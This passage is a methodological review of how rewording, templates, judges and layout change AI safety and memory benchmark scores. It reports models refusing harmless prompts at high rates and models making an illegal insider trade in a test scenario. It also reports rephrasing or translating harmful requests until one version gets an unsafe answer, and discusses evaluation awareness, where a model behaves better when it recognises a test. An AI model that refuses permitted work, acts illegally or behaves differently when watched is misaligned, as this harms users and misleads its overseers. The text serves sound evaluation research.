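- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back
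- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by a language model

They prepared every version in advance, because a model asked to rephrase a harmful request may refuse or distort it. All five models therefore received identical text. The table shows the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer. The averages are calculated from the published rates for each wording.

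| Model | Original wording | Average of the five wordings | Worst single wording | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. No single kind of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the original, six were significant after correction for multiple tests, and five of those were decreases in the unsafe rate. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5% when the requests were in Chinese. Few answers changed in most comparisons, so the tests could have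 missed moderate effects.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the new unsafe answers were due to chance. They sent the original wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times, at the setting that minimises random variation. DeepSeek-V3's text nearly always changed between runs, but neither model went from a safe answer to an unsafe one on any request. Chance therefore explains very little of the effect in these two models. They did not run this check on the other three models.

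Whether the original wording understates the danger depends on what the score is meant to estimate. The figure in the last column can rise but not fall as a tester adds wordings, so it will exceed the original score for almost any model. It is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep rewording a request until one version works. The average is more relevant to people who ask once in their own words, although they would not use these five wordings equally often. For three of the five models, the original wording gave a higher unsafe rate than the average.

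Some of the averages may be too low because rewriting made some requests less harmful. A language model classified 82.4% of the indirect questions as keeping the harmful intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the other versions. DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate fell to 6.8% on the indirect questions, which may be partly because some of them were no longer dangerous. Faulty rewrites had less effect on the last column. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the versions that kept the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

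They also calculated how many wordings a tester would need. On average, one wording chosen at random exposed 53% of the requests that any of the five exposed, two exposed 73%, and three exposed 85%. These percentages don't show that three wordings are enough, because they leave out requests that none of the five exposed. A sixth wording might expose more, especially if it differed from the three versions that relied on machine translation.

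Rewording also made models refuse some harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues put 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusals, through the same process. For between 6.0% and 18.0% of these prompts, models answered the original wording but refused at least one reworded version. The harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

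The study had no control rewrites and its original requests did not share a template, so it measures sensitivity to wording in general.

### Paraphrasing a template

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) did use templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*, and found effects in both directions. They replaced the harmful phrases in existing prompts with labelled slots, translated these templates and filled the slots with new harmful phrases. In each language, every prompt had a main template and two paraphrases of it, each with about five sets of fillings.

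They applied this method to 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages and 500 WildGuardMix prompts in 44 languages. The table shows the unsafe-answer rate with the paraphrased templates minus the rate with the main ones, in percentage points.

| Model | HarmBench | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.61 | +1.89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.15 | +0.98 |
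| Gemma-4-31B | −0.55 | +1.11 |
| Apertus-8B | −1.91 | +1.57 |
| Apertus-70B | −3.10 | +3.69 |

Six of the seven models gave fewer unsafe answers to the paraphrased prompts on HarmBench, but all seven gave more on WildGuardMix. Results from one collection would therefore not have predicted the overall direction of the change on the other.

Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the form of the original prompts explains the difference. A HarmBench request is a single direct sentence, and a paraphrase mostly restates it. A WildGuardMix prompt is long and often built to get around a refusal, so a paraphrase can change its framing. This explanation is plausible but untested. The collections also differ in languages and kinds of harm, and the researchers excluded garbled responses only for WildGuardMix.

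Even the HarmBench result depends on how one counts. Olmo's overall unsafe rate was lower with the paraphrases than with the main template, but it was higher in 3,351 combinations of request and language and lower in 2,795. For example, if a paraphrase raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 10% for three requests and lowered it from 80% to 40% for a fourth, the average would fall by 2.5 percentage points even though most requests got worse. Benchmark builders should therefore report both the average change and the number of items that changed in each direction.

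The fillings also affected the results. Apertus-70B gave an unsafe answer to 14.4% of the WildGuardMix templates when Neuwinger and colleagues counted only the first set of fillings, and to 25.8% at least once when they counted all the sets. For 5.8% of the templates, it answered unsafely with every set, compared with 0.14% expected if unsafe answers were independent across sets. They conclude that the template itself carries risk. But each template also comes from a particular request, and models may comply more readily with some requests however they are worded.

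Each template also had a benign counterpart, made by filling the same slots with harmless phrases. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to under 1% of the harmful prompts in both collections, but it refused 31.8% of the benign HarmBench prompts and 45.1% of the benign WildGuardMix ones. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable. Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. When they disagreed with a "benign" label, it was often because a softened or fictional prompt still seemed harmful to them.

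### A published prompt that makes models look worse

A widely used test prompt can also elicit more unsafe behaviour than other wordings of the same scenario. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines a prompt, first released in November 2023, that gives a model the chance to trade on inside information. Aithos wrote 200 variants, from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran each 100 times per model.

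Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in over 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with the much shorter variants. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and rarely with much shorter or much longer variants. For these two models, a test that used only the published prompt would overstate how often they fail in the scenario as a whole. Llama 2 failed more often as prompts got longer, and its failure rate with the published prompt did not stand out. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade.

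Aithos suspects that the training data for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 included the prompt, which made the models oversensitive to it. The evidence for this is weak. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the published prompt, so the exact wording did not matter. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst on the published prompt and variants close to it, although Aithos believes its training ended too early to include the prompt.

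Selection could explain some of the pattern. A prompt that reliably provokes bad behaviour is more likely to be published, and most changes to it would then make it less effective. Aithos likewise suggests that the prompt may be close to the most provocative wording. A much shorter variant might also leave out some of the pressure that leads the model to misbehave.

The account of Llama 3.3 is also inconsistent, with near-perfect refusal on much longer variants in one passage and high failure rates on them in another. All 200 variants describe one scenario, so the results may not apply to other safety tests.

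A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that rewording will make a model look less safe, and can't correct a score by a standard amount. Rewording had close to no effect in *PersistBench*, while ROME's disguised risks made models worse at recognising unsafe behaviour. In the studies above, the direction of the effect varied with the model, the source of the prompts and whether the score was an average or a worst case. The builder has to decide first whether the score should estimate the average or the worst case, and then measure the effect of rewording on that benchmark.

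### Asking for a judgement or an action

The instruction telling the model how to respond is also part of the template. In Dana's clinic, an assistant might recognise that an order is dangerous when a doctor asks "Is this order safe?" but still draft it when told to.

*SameFact*, a benchmark of 300 pairs whose members differ in one safety fact, directly tests how rewording prompts changes safety scores. Chen and colleagues presented each pair in three ways. In the judgement version, the model had to allow or block a proposed action. In the checkpoint version, it had to choose between taking the action and stopping. In the open version, it continued the task and could also choose a different action.

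The safety score measures how much the safety fact changed the model's response. For judgements, it is the percentage of unsafe cases the model blocked minus the percentage of safe cases it blocked. For actions, it is the percentage of safe cases in which the model took the proposed action minus the percentage of unsafe cases in which it did. A perfect model would score 100, and a model whose responses didn't depend on the fact would score zero.

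| Model | Judgement | Checkpoint | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |

Every model responded most to the fact when judging and least when choosing freely. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions as a judge but took 98.3% of them when choosing freely. A safety score based on its judgements would be almost no help in predicting its actions.

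Faulty pairs can't easily explain the drop, because all three versions used the same pairs. Two reviewers checked 120 of them on five criteria, and both passed 105 on all five. The three versions also stayed in the same order when Chen and colleagues left out each of the 43 template families in turn.

Unlike the open version, the checkpoint version includes instructions stating that the model is only making a decision and that no tool will run, and it removes the options for other actions. To separate the effects of these two differences, Chen and colleagues tested all four combinations. The decision-only instructions increased the effect of the safety fact in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points on average. Removing the options for other actions increased it by 20.4 points for DeepSeek and reduced it by 6.3 points for Gemma, even though models hardly ever chose those options when they had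 them.

The experiment shows that a rewrite stress test should keep the response instructions fixed. It doesn't show which part of the decision-only instructions mattered, because they combine several statements.

### Recognising a test or its layout

Telling a model that no tool will run may also suggest that it is being tested, though Chen and colleagues did not examine this. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in real use.

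Researchers can look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They typically train the probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two differ in layout as well as purpose, so the probe may learn to detect only the layout.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a text's layout from its purpose in a test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova used a language model to rewrite real user requests as multiple-choice or structured word problems, and took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as test material without a benchmark layout. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the paired probe on all four kinds of text. The table shows how often each probe labelled a text as a test.

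| Text | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe's output matched the layout almost perfectly and did not depend on where the text came from. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout, which works much like a control rewrite, had almost no effect.

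The rewriting model had added answers to some of the restructured requests, which at first hid part of the effect. The standard probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

Devbunova takes the paired probe's results as a sign that it learned to detect context. But its training and test examples came from the same four collections, so it may have learned to recognise each collection instead. An isolated line of dialogue is also only a rough approximation of a conversational test.

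The study shows that a high score from a standard probe is poor evidence of evaluation awareness, though it doesn't rule out such awareness. Neither probe labelled any HarmBench or AdvBench prompt as a test, although all of them come from safety benchmarks. The study covers only one small model and simple probes, and it doesn't test whether layout changes how safely the model behaves.

### Keeping the judge fixed

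A safety score depends on the judge that labels the responses as well as on the model that writes them. In a hypothetical example, a model gives dangerous help on 20 of 100 original prompts and on 20 of the 100 reworded ones. If one judge flags 18 of the first 20 responses and a different judge flags 12 of the second 20, the measured unsafe rate falls from 18% to 12%, even though the model gave dangerous help equally often.

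Switching between similar judges can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge and had GPT-4o relabel 250 responses. The judges flagged almost the same number as unsafe, 21 and 19, but disagreed about 12 responses, which implies that one judge alone flagged seven and the other alone flagged five. Using one judge for the original prompts and the other for the reworded prompts could therefore make 2% to 3% of cases look newly unsafe even if the responses hadn't changed. The real effect in the study was only 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

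Zhou and colleagues also tried a cruder judge, a program that searches for set phrases. It labelled under 1% of responses unsafe, so it would have missed the effect.

Keeping the judge fixed means using the same model version, instructions and settings for every version of an item. The judge is usually a language model, so rewording its instructions can change its labels, just as rewording a test prompt can change an answer. The judge should also be given the same description of the request each time. Zhou and colleagues always gave their judge the original harmful request, so that an indirect question would not make the same response seem less harmful.

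A fixed judge can still be less accurate on some versions than others, for example if it misses dangerous advice in Chinese. To check this, a person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement between the person and the judge on which responses were unsafe, measured by kappa, was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed versions. The judge was therefore fairly reliable in all three, though less so in Chinese and the mixed versions. With only 55 responses in each of those two groups, the check could have missed a moderate bias.

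## Building and reporting a benchmark that does not rest on a template

Benchmark builders can prevent most template cues by deciding what is true, and what the system should do, before anyone writes a sentence. They can then change the wording without changing the answers.

### Five construction steps

The builder first puts the facts and correct actions in a table, with one row for each pair, such as Dana's in the invented clinic example. The builder can then check that no drug, patient or position in the store goes with one action more often than the other. Such patterns are easy to miss in finished items. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a similar pattern in CV-Bench, a template-based vision test. Books were the closer object in 60 of 64 depth questions, so a model could get most of those right without the picture. Using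 a table makes the benchmark less realistic, because the table holds only situations that the builder thought of.

Next, the builder has several writers or language models turn the rows into text without a shared sentence pattern. This prevents repeated phrases such as "safety constraint". Using a larger set of patterns helps less. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a proposed framework for agents that remember their users, generates its 180 test scenarios from paraphrase patterns and says that this reduces template bias without removing it. Free text takes longer to check because a writer may omit the decisive fact or add one that changes the answer.

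Different people should write the requests and the stored entries. One is told about Dana's allergy and writes the note, the other is given the drug order and writes the request, and neither sees the other's text. If the two texts still share words, such as Dana's name, the writers chose them independently, so those words are more likely to occur in real use. Some notes and requests won't fit together, so somebody has to check each pair.

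The same writers should produce the distractors under the same instructions, so that the gold entry doesn't stand out by its style. It shouldn't stand out by its subject either. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), distractors of the same type as the gold entry were about as hard as near-identical ones, while mixed types made the questions 18 to 47 points easier. Dana's store therefore needs other medical notes as well as notes about appointments. The builder has to check each note against the table, because a second note about a penicillin allergy would change the correct action in the pollen member.

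Finally, the builder sets aside whole templates for the final test and never shows them to developers. Splitting the items at random would put every template in both halves, and a system tuned on one half could learn the patterns of the other. For example, Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated with the templates of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, but from different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The training questions also shared the test's typical answers, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the 18.8 points. Holding out templates makes the final score less precise. If a builder keeps four of ten templates for the final test, the score rests on only four independent patterns.

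### A memory benchmark that starts from the facts

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, built a memory benchmark in roughly this order, partly in response to faulty answer keys. LoCoMo's conversations were generated first and its answers extracted afterwards, and an outside audit found score-changing errors in 99 of the 1,540 answers.

The pipeline has five stages:

1. A program invents a user's life as a timeline of facts. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a rating of how quickly it tends to change, and a channel, such as a chat or a received email.
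2. A language model receives a list of facts for each event and writes the chat or email.
3. A checker confirms that every listed fact appears in the text. If one is missing, the model tries again, and after repeated failures the text stays in with a warning.
4. A program generates the questions and answers from the timeline, without using the text.
5. A model that can read the user's whole history tries to answer each generated question. It managed 215 of 220, and Spencer dropped the other five. They concerned facts that only another person's message supported, which the model declined to assert.

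The finished benchmark has 383 questions, including some that Spencer wrote by hand. An assistant without memory scored about 15% for each user. Three of the 15 question types reward declining to assert something, which probably accounts for most of that score.

Spencer's main finding was that the ranking of memory systems changed with the length of the history. A system that keeps a summary of limited size fell from 81.2% after three weeks to 78.4% after nine, while one that stores facts as a graph rose from 75.9% to 90.4%.

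The pipeline does more to ensure correct answers than to prevent repeated wording. The stored text varies, but the questions come from about 20 templates that use the same timeline fields as the stored facts. A question may therefore share a field's wording with the message that answers it. Spencer reports no results for reworded questions or a template-only baseline, so the effect of any shared wording is unknown.

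The checker also looks only for missing facts, not for facts the writing model added. The final stage exposed one invented detail, but Spencer acknowledges that a model can answer correctly despite additions or accidental shortcuts.

The samples are small too. The nine-week histories cover six users, some of whom share an outline of work facts. The 14 questions that test resistance to planted false claims belong to one template family. The graph system passed all 14, but its true failure rate could be as high as 19% even if the questions were independent.

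Spencer designed the best-performing memory system after seeing results on the shorter histories, then fixed the design before generating the six users with long histories. The users in this final test were new, but the question templates apparently were reused. Spencer had not released the generator or the test data when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not check the wording.

### Blind-written items in a study of prospective memory

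*TriggerBench* tests prospective memory, the ability to remember to act when a later situation calls for it. In *Memory That Looks Forward*, Groff (2026) copied that benchmark's structure to test a retriever that has a ledger of the user's commitments. Each entry records a date or condition and links to the remark in which the user made the commitment. When a new message meets the condition, the retriever multiplies the remark's similarity score by 1.3.

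Groff began with five pilot dialogues and adjusted their wording against the dense retriever used for scoring. Groff concluded that this had made them artificially difficult and excluded them from the main results. A language model then wrote 48 new dialogues without access to the retriever. Groff measured each one once and did not reword any individual item in response to its score.

Groff kept both hard and easy dialogues. A dialogue counted as hard if the plain retriever ranked the remark in the bottom half of the earlier turns, and as easy otherwise.

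| Dialogues | Tasks | Recall@5, plain retriever | Recall@5, with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 22 | 0.000 | 0.955 |
| Easy | 74 | 0.554 | 1.000 |

The zero largely follows from the definition. Each dialogue has at least 15 filler turns, so a remark in the bottom half can't be among the first five. The scores with the ledger are an upper limit, because Groff built the ledger from the benchmark's own annotations. A real system would have to extract the commitments from the conversation and would miss some.

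The ledger also raised no resolved commitment into the top five in 53 tasks. This result was almost guaranteed if entries were marked correctly, because the retriever ignores any entry marked as resolved.

Only 11 of the 48 dialogues written blind were hard, which suggests that commitments and the situations that call for them often have enough in common for a dense retriever to match them. But the share of hard dialogues depends on the writing instructions. It rose from 17% in the first batch to 29% in the second, after Groff told the model to avoid shared names. If Groff had discarded the easy dialogues, as many builders do, readers could not have seen how uncommon the hard ones were.

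The ledger's conditions match keywords and dates, so they might depend on how the new message is worded. To test this, an author who had never seen the matching rules reworded 16 of these messages. The rules matched 13 of them (81%). Recall@5 on the hard messages was 0.818, which must mean 9 of 11 in a set this small.

The three failures show that ordinary rewording can make the rules fail, but 16 messages are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 16 is 54% to 96%, and narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 60 reworded messages. Even if the rules had recognised all 16 originals, three losses and no gains would give p = 0.25 in an exact McNemar test. One person's rewording may also be unusually easy or hard to match. Groff presents the results as preliminary and calls the condition matcher the weakest part of the design.

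### When a benchmark already has a cue

Repair makes sense when the facts and answers are sound and the fault lies in the text or the set-up. Huang's synthetic test is a repaired version of an earlier one. In the earlier version, the distractors carried a marker, and a template fault left no word in the request to identify the fact. The strongest methods could also search the whole history, while the weakest saw only a few entries. Huang gave the distractors the same sentence form as the other facts, restored the missing word and compared methods that had access to the same entries. Huang reports that memory that uses the request leads by 68.7 points in a comparison like the original one and by 15.5 points when access is equal, and attributes the difference to access, not wording.

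Rewriting only the queries is the easiest fix. Tao et al. (2026), in *MemConflict*, kept the histories and correct answers fixed and reworded only the queries, so that they no longer directly matched the stored text. Rewording the queries does not remove any cues in the stored entries.

Another option is to delete the items whose answers are easiest to guess from answer statistics. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions this way. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. But the deletions also changed what the test covered, because they removed 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the result as a separate benchmark,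 not a replacement. Deletion would not work for a benchmark in which every gold entry has the cue, because no items would remain.

Reporting results on both the original and the repaired version is best when others have already published scores on the original, since scores on the repaired version can't be compared with theirs. Reporting both also shows which conclusions depended on the wording. *MemShift* (2026), a study of personal memory, ran its main experiment on ten simulated collections of messages and on rewritten copies of them. All five main comparisons kept their direction, but one effect on accuracy shrank by 7.4 points in one condition and 4.4 in another.

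*MemShift* rewrote only 0.9% of its text. The rest was newsletters that kept their templates and held none of the needed facts. The messages that held those facts may therefore have become easier to pick out by style, so the stable comparisons don't rule out every template artefact.

A builder should withdraw a claim when it fails on the repaired items or when nobody can rerun the systems behind it, though the rest of the benchmark may still be useful. In Huang's synthetic test, a dense retriever did no better than simple word matching when the request named the fact. Huang repeated the experiment with questions and sentences from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and the dense retriever led by 6.0 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.3) when the whole history was available. Huang withdrew the claim that the two were equivalent and attributed the earlier result to the generator, whose requests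 matched their facts word for word. The main claim, that no retriever can find an entry the system has already discarded, held on both sets.

### A reporting list, applied to Dana's clinic

The table below applies a reporting list to an invented benchmark of 100 pairs like Dana's, with ten entries in each store. The recall figures are for the hypothetical retriever A.

| What to report | Dana's benchmark (invented) |
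|---|---|
| Original and rewritten scores | Recall@1 of 90% on the original items, 86% on the control rewrites and 65% on the cue-removing rewrites |
| Template-only baseline | 70% on the original items and 12% on the cue-removing rewrites, with chance at 10% |
| Number of templates | Ten, with ten pairs each |
| Rewrite rules | "Given the safety constraint" becomes "In the usual format", and the note loses its prefix |
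| Rejections | 8 of 108 pairs dropped before scoring, because a rewrite changed the allergy or sounded odd with "pollen" |
| Interval clustered by template | Cue-specific loss of 21 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 27 |
| Pair accuracy | 78% on the original items, 75% on the control rewrites and 58% on the cue-removing rewrites |

If a benchmark's templates were themselves generated from earlier templates, the report should give the number of earlier ones too. *TriggerBench* has 1,265 reminder tasks built from 488 scenario outlines, but Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 of those outlines by hand and used a language model to produce more from them. Outlines that came from the same original may share its wording, so a reviewer would want results grouped by the 82 originals as well.

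*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) offers a useful format for the intervals. It treats 12 independently written templates as the units of analysis and reports the average effect, the spread and the range across them. When a benchmark pools results from several models, each resample should use the same templates for every model, as in *Many Steps into One* (2026). *The Memory Trust Gap* also reports the effect of grouping, which made its intervals 1.1 to 2.2 times as wide but left every significant main effect significant.

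A benchmark's builder should report when items were rejected as well as how many, because a builder who drops items after seeing the scores can choose the result. *The Memory Trust Gap* fixed its 300 scenarios in advance and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change. When Opoku and Banahene found an ungrammatical rewrite after scoring, they left it in and included it in the material they released for review.

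A reviewer of Dana's benchmark would see that a retriever that can't see the medical content finds 70% of the original notes, so the builder could not claim that the assistant finds allergy notes 90% of the time. The 65% is a better estimate for doctors who don't mention a constraint, if their requests and notes resemble the rewritten ones. Since the facts and correct actions are sound, the builder should repair the benchmark and publish both sets of scores. Before using it to choose an assistant for a real clinic, the builder should add new templates, because ten are too few to show how the assistant would handle other wording.
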